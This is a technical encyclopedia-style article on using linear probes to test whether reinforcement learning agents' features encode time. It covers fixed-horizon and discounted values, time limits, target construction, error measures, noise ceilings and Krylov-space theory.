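# Linear probing of temporal information in reinforcement learning representations

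## Time, value and representation in reinforcement learning

Linear probing of temporal information tests whether the internal features of a reinforcement learning agent carry information about time. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns each observation into a vector of numbers, called features. To probe them, an experimenter freezes the network and fits linear regressions from the features to predictions of future reward over different spans of time, called horizons, such as the next one, ten or thousand steps. The experimenter then compares the error across horizons. The main question is when a good or bad linear fit at different horizons is evidence that the features encode time. Few published studies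 run exactly this test on trained agents, so much of the relevant evidence comes from theory, simulation and experiments designed for other purposes.

### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action according to its policy (a rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness) and receives a single number as a reward. The state of the environment is a description that, together with the agent's action, contains everything from the past that would help predict what happens next. This is called the Markov property, and a decision problem with this property is a Markov decision process.

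An observation does not always identify the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door, where many places in the maze look the same but may each require a different action. A similar problem in the features is called state aliasing, where different states have the same or nearly the same feature vector. Two moments that differ only in time can be aliased in this way.

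An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{n \ge 1} \gamma^{\,n-1} R_{t+n}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The value function gives the expected return from a state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$:

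$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ after a delay of 15 steps and as $0.99^{17} = 0.84$ after 17. Murphy also interprets $\gamma$ as a survival probability. If the interaction has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, an agent with $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ can expect to last on the order of $T$ steps. This is why people call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the horizon of a discounted value, which is 20 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, though. Since $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that earns a steady reward forever gets more than a third of its discounted value from after step 100.

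A fixed-horizon value has a hard edge. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, built learning algorithms around values of this kind, which count a set number $H$ of future steps and ignore the rest. Without discounting, the definition is

$$v^H_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_{t+H} \mid S_t = s\,],$$

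where any reward after the end of the episode counts as zero.

Suppose that from some state the policy is certain to earn 1 on the third step, 5 on the sixth, and nothing otherwise. The fixed-horizon values for $H = 1$ to $6$ are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The discounted value with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.9^2 \times 1 + 0.9^5 \times 5$, or about 3.76. Many other reward schedules have the same discounted value, so it does not determine when the rewards arrive. The fixed-horizon values show the timing, because subtracting each value from the next gives the reward expected on a single step. For example, the reward expected on step six is $v^6 - v^5 = 5$. De Asis and colleagues point to this as an extra predictive ability of agents that learn every horizon. The subtraction also works for linear fits. If one set of weights on the features yields $v^6$ and another yields $v^5$, the difference between the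 weights gives a linear prediction of the reward on step six.

### The network as features plus a linear layer

Before deep learning, engineers usually chose the features by hand (distances, velocities and the like), and the learning algorithm adjusted only the weights of a linear sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the limits of that arrangement plain: if the features leave something out, the algorithm cannot recover it. A deep network can be read in the same way. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) writes the value function as

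$$V = \Phi \mathbf{w},$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ holds one row of features for each state and $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of weights. Training a deep agent changes $\Phi$ and $\mathbf{w}$ together. $\Phi$ is the agent's representation, and in practice it usually means the output of the last hidden layer, since everything after that point is linear. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, adopt this reading too and describe it as widely used in the field.

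A linear regressor is therefore a natural test of the features, because it has the same form as the agent's output layer. If it predicts the ten-step value well, changing only the output weights would let the network produce ten-step values. A more flexible regressor could do the remaining computation itself, so its success would be harder to attribute to the features.

*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions a trivial way to represent a single policy's value, which is to use one feature equal to the value itself and give it a weight of 1. This representation is perfect at the horizon the agent trained on but may be useless at every other horizon. An agent with an accurate value estimate will therefore pass a linear test at its training horizon almost by construction, so tests at other horizons are the informative ones.

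The name "linear probe" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of a network, without letting these classifiers affect the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block. Since no layer can add information about the image that its input lacked, the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. A linear probe may therefore fail even when the information is present, because the information is in a form that a linear classifier can't easily use.

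A successful probe does not on its own show that the network learned anything, because random features can be quite good. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network for handwritten digits already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Four meanings of "encoding time"

The claim that an agent's features encode time can mean at least four things:

- Elapsed time: the features determine how many steps have passed since the episode began, or since some cue.
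- Remaining time: they determine how many steps are left before the episode ends.
- Time to reward: they determine how many steps will pass before the next expected reward.
- Value at many horizons: the same features support good predictions of value for short, medium and long horizons.

Consider a coffee kiosk on a railway platform. It opens at 9:00. A train stops at 9:10 and every 20 minutes after that, each train brings 30 euros of sales at once, and nobody buys anything in between. The kiosk closes at 12:00 on weekdays and at 11:00 on Saturdays. Let one minute be one step and let sales be the reward. At 10:35 things stand as follows:

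| | Weekday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 95 min | 95 min |
| Time to reward | 15 min | 15 min |
| Remaining time | 85 min | 25 min |
| Value, next 10 min | €0 | €0 |
| Value, next 20 min | €30 | €30 |
| Value, next 60 min | €90 | €30 |

An attendant who has a stopwatch but does not know what day it is can tell exactly how much time has passed, but not whether the next hour will bring in 90 euros or 30. If the trains run late, the attendant can no longer use the stopwatch to predict the next sale either. The platform display still helps predict the next sale, but it does not indicate when closing time is.

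Value prediction differs from all of these, and the difference matters for probing because a linear fit to value can be perfect with no information about time and poor with complete information about elapsed time. Away from closing time, every 20-minute span contains exactly one train, so the 20-minute value is always 30 euros. An attendant with no sense of time can predict it perfectly, and a linear regressor needs only its constant term. The 10-minute value is 30 euros if a train is due within ten minutes and 0 if not. When the trains are punctual, the stopwatch reading is enough to determine which. But the value switches every ten minutes, so a straight line fitted to the stopwatch reading does little better than guessing the average, 15 euros, every time.

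### Time limits and the clock as part of the state

Closing time belongs to the kiosk's environment, since it changes what will happen next. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, made the same point about the time limits that many training environments impose, where every episode stops after $T$ steps at the latest. If the task is to earn as much as possible before the cut-off, then two moments can match in every physical respect and still have different futures, because different numbers of steps remain. The remaining time $T-t$ is then part of the state, and the value function has to depend on it:

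$$v_\pi(s, T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T \mid S_t = s\,]$$

When episodes end after $T$ steps, an agent without a clock cannot distinguish states that differ only in the time remaining. Episodes therefore seem to end at random, and the apparent probability of ending in a given state depends on the agent's behavior. An agent that never leaves its starting state would estimate a probability of $1/T$ per step of ending there, while one that always leaves immediately would estimate zero.

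The smallest example in the paper has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives a reward of $-1$ on every later step. With $r$ steps left, jumping earns $2-r$ in total, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot tell one visit to A from another, and always makes the same choice there, either jumps at once or never jumps. Neither policy earns more than 0 when the episode length $T$ exceeds 1.

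The effect also appears in learned values. Pardo and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that learns both a policy and a value estimate, to train agents to balance a pole with a limit of 1,000 steps. The value estimate correctly fell as the end approached when the agent received the remaining time as an input, but it was constant when the agent did not. Across a wider set of simulated control tasks, agents given the remaining time did better on several, and at $\gamma = 1$ the agents without it often failed badly.

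How much value depends on remaining time varies with the horizon $H$. If the reward is always 1 per step, the fixed-horizon value with $r$ steps left is $\min(H, r)$. In a 1,000-step episode, the 10-step value is therefore 10 until the last few steps, whereas the 500-step value depends on remaining time for half of the episode. With discounting, the change is more gradual. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is close to 100 at the start, about 63 with 100 steps left and about 10 with 10 left. Once $H$ is at least as long as the longest possible episode, the fixed-horizon value equals the undiscounted value of the rest of the episode. A probe with short-horizon targets can easily miss remaining time because those targets hardly depend on it.

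Where the clock enters the agent also affects what a probe can find. Zhang and colleagues followed Pardo's advice and added the current time step to the state in their robot simulations, so a probe that recovers elapsed time from such an agent may only have found an input that survived the trip through the network. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, put the clock somewhere else. They observed that the standard control benchmarks have a fixed time limit and that most value functions ignore it. Their network outputs a reward rate $\hat r(s)$ and an offset $\hat V'(s)$, and a formula outside the network multiplies the rate by the discounted time left:

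$$\hat V(s_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\Big)\, \hat r(s_t) + \hat V'(s_t)$$

This agent can have an accurate, time-dependent value estimate while its features hold no clock at all.

Many agents perform adequately without any time input, and Pardo and colleagues list reasons why. The time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or the discount factor so small that the missing time information has little effect. Observations may also contain something that correlates with time, such as the distance a running robot has covered. If the limit is fixed, elapsed time is as informative as remaining time, and an agent with some memory could in principle count the steps. Networks that take a stack of recent observations, and recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, may partly make up for the missing input. Probing is most interesting for agents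 without a time input, because the network had to infer any time information found in their features.

Engineers often impose a time limit only to give the agent varied experience, when the real aim is behaviour that continues indefinitely, such as walking. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm treat the cut-off as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state reached, as if the episode had continued. The correct value then does not depend on the steps left before the cut-off, so the agent's features do not need to encode remaining time.

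## Building a linear probe with value targets at several horizons

Fitting the probe is ordinary regression, but producing the targets is harder because the value of a state is an average over many possible futures, and a recorded episode contains only one. This difference matters much more at long horizons than at short ones, so a careless choice of target can change how the probe's error varies with horizon even when the features stay the same.

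### The procedure

1. Fix the policy. A value function belongs to one policy, so the experimenter freezes the agent's weights and any exploration settings.
2. Run the policy for many episodes and set some whole episodes aside for testing.
3. At every step, store the feature vector $\phi_t$ from the chosen layer, the reward, and a flag for whether the episode ended there.
4. Choose a set of horizons and compute a value target $y^H_t$ for every stored step at each of them.
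5. Fit a separate ridge regression for each horizon. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
6. Predict the targets in the held-out episodes and plot the error against the horizon.

If $X$ is the matrix with one row of features per stored step, and both features and targets have had their means subtracted, the weights for horizon $H$ are

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_H = \arg\min_{\mathbf w} \sum_t \big(y^H_t - \mathbf w^\top \phi_t\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf w \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf y^H .$$

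This problem has exactly one solution for any penalty $\lambda > 0$. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) builds on this property and notes that the states an agent visits often don't span the feature space. When they don't, many weight vectors fit the data equally well without a penalty.

Only $\mathbf y^H$ changes with the horizon, so one matrix inversion is enough for all the horizons. Subtracting the weights of neighbouring horizons still gives the weights of a probe for the reward on a single step, provided that the targets are sums of recorded rewards and $\lambda$ is the same at every horizon. Separate regressions also keep the horizons from interfering with each other. A single network trained on all of them at once tends to fit the horizons with the largest returns best, and those are usually the long ones.

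Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) encountered that problem in *Gamma-Nets* and multiplied each loss by $1-\gamma$ to limit it. Their set-up is otherwise close to the procedure above. They took a Rainbow agent (a deep agent for Atari video games) that had trained on Centipede for 25 million frames, froze it, and saved its rewards and the activations of its final core layer. They then trained a predictor on the saved features, but it had five layers, so it was not a linear probe.

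The tested horizons were 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps. Spacing them roughly this way is sensible because evenly spaced discount factors cluster at short horizons. The range from $\gamma = 0$ to $0.5$, for example, covers only horizons of one to two steps.

### Sampled returns and exact values

The sampled return is the easiest target to compute. It is the sum of the $H$ rewards that followed step $t$, and one set of running reward totals per episode is enough to compute it at every horizon. It equals the true value on average, but it is noisy because each sample reflects only one possible future.

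With a simulator, the experimenter can save a state, restore it many times, run the policy from it each time (a rollout) and average the returns. Sherstan and colleagues started at a random point between 10 and 100 steps into each episode and saved the state of the game and the agent every 30 steps after that. For Centipede, this gave 269 evaluation states. They ran 1,000 rollouts from each state to the end of the episode and used the average return as the reference value. This method takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible with a physical robot, which cannot return to exactly the same state a thousand times.

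In a small task with known rules, no sampling is necessary. Let $\mathbf r$ hold the expected next reward in each state and $P$ the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Then

$$\mathbf v^H = \mathbf r + P\,\mathbf v^{H-1}, \quad \mathbf v^0 = 0, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf v_\gamma = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}\mathbf r .$$

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues used exact values in a simulated chain of 100 states, so that any error had to come from the features and the shape of the value function. This approach quickly becomes impractical as tasks grow. If the value depends on remaining time, a table of exact values needs an entry for every state at every number of remaining steps, so 100 states with a 1,000-step limit require 100,000 entries.

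### Fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning

A third option is to learn the targets. Temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate after every step, using the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. In the fixed-horizon version from De Asis and colleagues, the estimate for horizon $i$ borrows from the estimate for horizon $i-1$. Without discounting, the update for $i = 1, \dots, H$ is

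$$V^i(S_t) \leftarrow V^i(S_t) + \alpha\big[R_{t+1} + V^{i-1}(S_{t+1}) - V^i(S_t)\big], \qquad V^0 = 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that the next ten rewards consist of the next one and the nine after that. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses the same update for the values of state-action pairs.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor from A to B to C and then leaves, with a reward of 1 for leaving. All estimates start at zero and $\alpha = 1$. After the first walk, every estimate for C is 1. On the second walk, each estimate for B is set to the estimate for C at one horizon shorter, so $V^1(B)$ stays at 0 while $V^2(B)$ and all longer ones become 1. On the third walk, A is updated from B in the same way, so $V^1(A)$ and $V^2(A)$ stay at 0 while $V^3(A)$ and all longer ones become 1. All the estimates are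 now correct. The reward is three steps away from A and took three walks to reach its estimates. With smaller step sizes, it takes many more. In a task with positive rewards, stopping training too early therefore gives targets that are too low, usually with the largest errors at long horizons.

No estimate in this scheme depends on itself. The one-step estimate has a stable target from the start, the two-step estimate has one once the one-step estimate has settled, and so on for longer horizons. Ordinary temporal-difference learning lacks this order and relies on the discount factor to shrink old errors. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) states formally that an error can move only to longer horizons and disappears after $H$ moves.

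The difference is easiest to see in Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem where all rewards are zero. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can drive linear weights to infinity there because the training data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. De Asis and colleagues learned 100 horizons on this problem, in 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps. The weights for the longest horizon swung widely and then converged to the correct answer. In *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis (2024) attributes the swings partly to starting every horizon with the same weights, and found that updating the short horizons first greatly reduced them. De Asis adds that the stability argument holds for separate linear outputs on features that have settled, but fails when the horizons share hidden layers that are still changing. The argument therefore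 applies to separate linear probes on frozen features.

Running this update on the features being probed, however, makes the learned values linear functions of those features, so a probe fitted to those values will score perfectly whatever the features contain. The targets need to come from a table or a separate network, ideally with a check against rollouts at some states.

Nor is the linear version of the update a good substitute for the regression itself. Write $\Pi$ for the operation that replaces a value function with its best linear fit. Regression on true values gives $\Pi \mathbf v^i$. The temporal-difference update settles at $\hat{\mathbf v}^i = \Pi(\mathbf r + P\hat{\mathbf v}^{i-1})$, and its error is

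$$\mathbf v^i - \hat{\mathbf v}^i = (\mathbf v^i - \Pi \mathbf v^i) + \Pi P\,(\mathbf v^{i-1} - \hat{\mathbf v}^{i-1}).$$

The first term is the error of the best linear fit. The second carries over the error from the previous horizon. A failure to represent the five-step value can therefore show up again at fifty steps, even if the features could represent the fifty-step value well.

Learned targets carry these risks, but they are less noisy than sampled returns. If the reward depends only on the current state, as in the experiments of Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, the only randomness in the learned target comes from the next state, whereas a sampled return includes the randomness of every step up to the horizon. De Asis and colleagues describe a compromise that sums $n$ real rewards and then adds a learned estimate of the rest, which requires only $H/n$ value functions when $n$ divides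 $H$. For a horizon of 100 and $n = 10$, each step takes 19 operations instead of 100.

The agent's own critic is a convenient source of targets because it already exists, but it changes along with the features during training. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) showed in *Short-to-Long* that a change in the estimate for a state $k$ steps ahead reaches the current learned target multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and by a factor that does not depend on the discount. At 32 steps, the effect is 21 times as large for $\gamma = 0.99$ as for $\gamma = 0.9$.

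They also measured the drift on 16 Atari games by recomputing the targets on the same recorded trajectories at 51 points in training. Three supporting networks had horizons of 4, 12 and 35 steps in one version and 100 steps in the other. The shorter-horizon targets drifted less, relative to their initial spread, in all 64 paired runs. So a probe that takes its targets from the current critic at each checkpoint would mix changes in the features with changes in the targets, especially at long horizons.

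### States, layers and penalties

A regression fits best where it has the most data, so the probe's results depend on which episodes are used. Suppose a representation encodes elapsed time but not when the episode will end. If every episode in the dataset has the same length, the probe can still predict the remaining time from elapsed time alone. Including episodes of other lengths would reveal that the representation does not encode the end time.

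It is also important to use the same states at every horizon, because the effect of changing the data would otherwise be impossible to tell apart from the effect of the horizon. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) used different data for its two probing tasks. It fitted linear probes to frozen Atari features to predict rewards and actions, with 100,000 frames for each task and a four-to-one split between training and evaluation. The frames for predicting rewards, which the paper likens to predicting value with a very small discount factor, came from early in another agent's training. The frames for predicting actions came from the end, when that agent was fully trained. This works for ranking representations on each task separately, but an error curve compares results across horizons.

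Choosing the layer takes the same care, because some agents have more than one last hidden layer. In the robot simulations of Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, the actor and critic share no layers, so a good fit to the critic's features would not show what information is available for choosing actions.

The ridge penalty makes the result depend on the units of the features. Consider one feature with standard deviation $s$ that is unrelated to the others, in a data set of $n$ steps. Ridge regression multiplies its least-squares weight by

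$$\frac{n s^2}{n s^2 + \lambda}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 100$, a feature with standard deviation 1 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with standard deviation 0.01 keeps only 1%. Even if the second feature tracked time precisely, the probe would barely use it. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training episodes. This can also magnify a feature that contains only numerical noise, so features that barely vary are worth checking separately.

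Scaling one feature at a time does not help when many features are near copies of each other. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, check for this by passing 1,000 states through the network and counting the singular values above 0.01. A singular value measures how strongly the features vary along one independent direction, so this count, called the feature rank, approximates the number of directions in use. At a rank of zero, every state gets the same vector. Reporting the rank next to the probe's errors is useful because features with a very low rank are likely to fail at most horizons for reasons that have little to do with time.

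The right size of penalty depends on how noisy the targets are, and long-horizon returns are usually noisier. One fixed $\lambda$ may be about right for $H = 1$ and far too weak for $H = 100$, which would make the long-horizon fit look unnecessarily bad. It is fairer to try the same range of penalties at each horizon and pick the best one for that horizon on a third set of episodes. If the penalties differ, subtracting one horizon's weights from another's no longer gives the exact fit for a single step's reward, so anyone who wants that fit would need to fit the reward directly.

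### Where episodes end

Rewards after a real ending count as zero, but after an interruption they are unknown. Standard code doesn't always distinguish the two. An example listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets the next state's value to zero whenever a single flag marks the episode as done, which is correct only for a real ending.

This mistake creates a false signal about time. For example, a simulator might interrupt a walking task after 1,000 steps, even though the task is meant to go on forever with a reward of 1 per step. The true 100-step value is always 100, but if the experimenter treats the missing rewards as zero, the target falls from 100 to 0 over the last 100 steps. A probe can fit this decline well only if the features encode elapsed time.

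One solution is to drop the steps that lack a full $H$ rewards after them. The experimenter should drop the same steps at every horizon, or the short and long horizons will again be tested on different states. With 1,000-step episodes and a longest horizon of 500, this discards about half of the data. If the simulator allows it, the experimenter can avoid this loss by letting the policy run past the interruption and using the extra steps only for their rewards.

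In a task that never ends, a discounted return includes infinitely many rewards, so a target computed from recorded data always omits some. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly describes sampled returns as unbiased if the episode is infinitely long. In practice, it is enough to record a limited number of steps after each probed state. If the reward is constant, cutting the sum after $n$ steps loses a share $\gamma^n$ of the value, so keeping the loss below 1% takes 90 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 459 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

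### Squared error, normalised error and R²

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between prediction and target. It is hard to compare across horizons because the targets have different sizes. If the values at 100 steps are 100 times as large as those at one step, the same relative error gives 10,000 times the squared error. To account for this, Sherstan and colleagues plotted the errors at each horizon divided by the largest mean error of any method at that horizon. Their plots therefore compare methods at a given horizon, and the rise or fall of a line between horizons has no direct meaning.

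The normalised representation error, which Zhang, Laroche and colleagues used for their simulated chain, divides by the size of the value function:

$$\text{NRE} = \frac{\min_{\mathbf w} \lVert X\mathbf w - \mathbf v \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf v \rVert_2}.$$

Here $X$ has one row for every state of the task and $\mathbf v$ contains the true values. The measure describes the best possible linear fit, without sampling or held-out data. It is zero for every value function if there are as many independent features as states.

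The third measure, $R^2$, compares the probe with a constant guess:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average target. A perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. On held-out episodes the score can be negative.

The last two measures can disagree sharply, because the normalised error counts the average value as something to explain. If the true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, and the fit includes a constant term, then over all states

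$$\text{NRE}^2 = (1 - R^2)\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \mu^2}.$$

The table gives the scores for values with a standard deviation of 5.

| | Squared error | NRE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value 0, constant guess | 25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mean value 0, half the variance explained | 12.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Mean value 100, constant guess | 25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean value 100, half the variance explained | 12.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

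With a mean of 100, a constant guess has a normalised error of only 5%, even though it does not distinguish between states. In tasks with mostly positive rewards, the mean grows with the horizon, which alone can make the normalised error fall at long horizons.

Sherstan and colleagues had the same problem with squared error. Some of their networks had the lowest error of all even though they always gave the same output, so the researchers also required a positive correlation between predictions and reference values. Correlation doesn't measure scale, however, so predictions ten times too large can still correlate perfectly.

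$R^2$ is the best default for an error curve, but it becomes unreliable when the values hardly vary. For the kiosk's constant 20-minute value, both sums in the formula are zero if the prediction is correct, so $R^2$ is undefined. Reporting the variance of the targets at each horizon reveals such cases. Even a high $R^2$ must be compared with results from untrained networks and control targets before it counts as evidence of learning.

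### Noise and overlapping returns

Sampled returns put a ceiling on $R^2$ that no features can exceed. Suppose each reward contains independent noise with variance 1. The noise in a 100-step return then has variance 100. If the true 100-step values vary between states with variance 25, the targets have a total variance of 125, and a probe that predicts every true value exactly gets an $R^2$ of $25/125 = 0.2$. Averaging $n$ rollouts per state divides the noise by $n$:

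$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + H\sigma^2/n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one reward. With 20 rollouts the noise variance falls to 5 and the ceiling rises to $25/30$, or about 0.83. With 1,000, as in the Centipede evaluation, it would be above 0.99.

Noise alone can therefore produce a downward curve. If the true values had variance 25 at every horizon, perfect features with one rollout per state would score 0.96 at one step, 0.71 at ten and 0.2 at a hundred. A reader could easily conclude that the representation encodes only short-term value. Discounting reduces the effect. In this example, the noise variance of a discounted return is $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, half that of the 100-step sum. Real noise is often worse than this, because one chance event, such as losing a life in a game, can change many later rewards in the same direction.

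The experimenter can estimate the highest $R^2$ possible against single-rollout returns by running two independent rollouts per state. The two returns share only the true value, so their correlation across states equals this maximum, which is 0.2 in the example. A probe that scores 0.15 against single returns therefore explains three quarters of the explainable variance. The extra rollouts are mainly needed for scoring. For fitting, 2,000 simulated steps allow either 20 rollouts of 100 steps from one state or one such rollout from each of 20 states, and the second option covers more of the task.

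Returns from the same episode also share noise. The 100-step returns at two neighbouring steps share 99 of their 100 rewards. If reward noise is independent across steps, the noise in two returns that start $k$ steps apart has a correlation of $1 - k/H$, for $k$ up to $H$. If the experimenter assigns individual steps to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test return has an almost identical return in the training set. Features that identify the episode, such as a score display or an unusual background, then let the regression fit the episode's noise in training and appear to predict it in the test set. An $R^2$ above the noise ceiling suggests this has happened. Splitting by whole episodes prevents it, and the validation split used to choose the penalty also needs to be by whole episodes.

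Overlapping windows also reduce the amount of independent data. One hundred episodes of 1,000 steps provide 100,000 one-step rewards but only 1,000 non-overlapping 100-step windows. For a layer with 512 features, that is about two windows per regression weight. When the features change slowly within an episode, the long-horizon probe may fail on held-out episodes simply because it had too little independent data. In that case, collecting more episodes should raise its score. Fresh rollouts from saved states avoid the noise that overlapping windows share, since each state gets its own set of futures.

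## Which value functions a linear regressor can reach: theory

With exact targets and data from every state, the probe's error would contain no noise but would still change with the horizon. It would be the error of the best linear fit, which depends on the features, the rewards and how the policy moves the agent between states. For a task with finitely many states, linear algebra shows which value functions a given set of features can fit.

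### One sequence of vectors for every horizon

As before, $\mathbf r$ holds the expected next reward in each state and $P$ the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Multiplying a vector by $P$ replaces each state's entry with the average entry one step later. So $P\mathbf r$ holds the reward that each state can expect on the second step, $P^2\mathbf r$ the reward on the third, and so on. Adding these up gives both kinds of value:

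$$\mathbf v^H = \mathbf r + P\mathbf r + \dots + P^{H-1}\mathbf r, \qquad \mathbf v_\gamma = \mathbf r + \gamma P\mathbf r + \gamma^2 P^2\mathbf r + \dots = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}\mathbf r .$$

The formulas apply different weights to the same vectors. The set of all weighted sums of these vectors is called a Krylov space. If the features span this space, so that each vector is a weighted sum of features, a linear regressor can fit the value at every horizon exactly.

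Although the sequence is infinite, its vectors span a finite-dimensional space. *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs* (Petrik, 2007) showed that a limited number of vectors from the start of the sequence is enough to build the value function. The number of independent vectors, $m$, is at most the number of states and can be much smaller. If the reward is always 1 and the task never ends, every vector in the sequence is the same, so $m = 1$ and a constant term fits every horizon. In the three-state corridor from A to B to C, with a reward for leaving C, the vectors are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so the features need three independent directions. If the kiosk never closes, it has $m = 20$, one for each minute of the train cycle, no matter what else changes on the platform.

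The converse also holds. Since $\mathbf v^H - \mathbf v^{H-1} = P^{H-1}\mathbf r$, features that fit horizons 1 to $m$ exactly must span the space. The same is true of features that fit any $m$ different discount factors exactly. A perfect fit at every horizon therefore means that the features linearly determine the expected reward on each future step. In the kiosk example, these expected rewards are enough to work out how many minutes remain until the next train. If the reward is constant, a perfect fit requires no information about time.

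A representation can contain all the information needed to compute a value function without a linear regressor being able to fit that function. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 per step, and the only feature is the number of steps left. The $H$-step value is $\min(H, \text{steps left})$, which is linear in this feature only when $H$ is at least 1,000. If all values of the feature are equally common, the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.02 at $H = 10$, 0.21 at 100, 0.80 at 500 and 1 at 1,000. To fit every horizon exactly, the agent would need 1,000 linearly independent features, even though together they would contain no more information about time than the single feature does.

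Checking that many vectors one by one would be tedious. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, identified two conditions that are enough for a perfect fit:

- A weighted sum of the features gives the expected next reward.
- Weighted sums of the features give the expected values of the features themselves one step later.

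The first condition puts $\mathbf r$ in the span of the features. The second means that multiplying any vector in the span by $P$ gives another vector in the span, so the span also contains $P\mathbf r$, $P^2\mathbf r$ and so on. Neither condition depends on the discount factor, so together they cover all horizons.

Parr and colleagues also worked out what happens when the conditions fail. They studied the weights $\mathbf w$ at which linear temporal-difference learning settles, and the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimated value and the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If $\Delta_R$ is the part of the reward that the features cannot predict, and $\Delta_\Phi$ the part of their own next values that they cannot predict, then

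$$\text{Bellman error} = \Delta_R + \gamma\,\Delta_\Phi \mathbf w .$$

The two terms can cancel. If the only feature is the value function itself, the Bellman error is zero even though the feature usually predicts neither the next reward nor its own next value. This cancellation depends on $\gamma$, so it normally fails at other discount factors. It explains the earlier warning that a good fit at the agent's training horizon is almost automatic. Song, Parr and colleagues later extended this kind of theory to tasks in which the agent chooses its actions, in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*.

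### Slow and fast components

To see how the error changes with the horizon when the features do not span the space, it helps to split the reward into eigenvectors of $P$. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the states that multiplication by $P$ only rescales, and the scaling factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A pattern with $\lambda = 0.99$ loses 1% of its expected size per step, while one with $\lambda = 0.5$ loses half. If $\mathbf r = \sum_j c_j \mathbf x_j$, where the $\mathbf x_j$ are eigenvectors, the sums above become

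$$\mathbf v_\gamma = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{1-\gamma\lambda_j}\,\mathbf x_j, \qquad \mathbf v^H = \sum_j c_j\,\frac{1-\lambda_j^H}{1-\lambda_j}\,\mathbf x_j .$$

For $\lambda_j = 1$, the fraction in the second formula equals $H$. As the horizon grows, components with $\lambda_j$ near 1 keep growing long after the others have levelled off. Petrik derived the discounted version.

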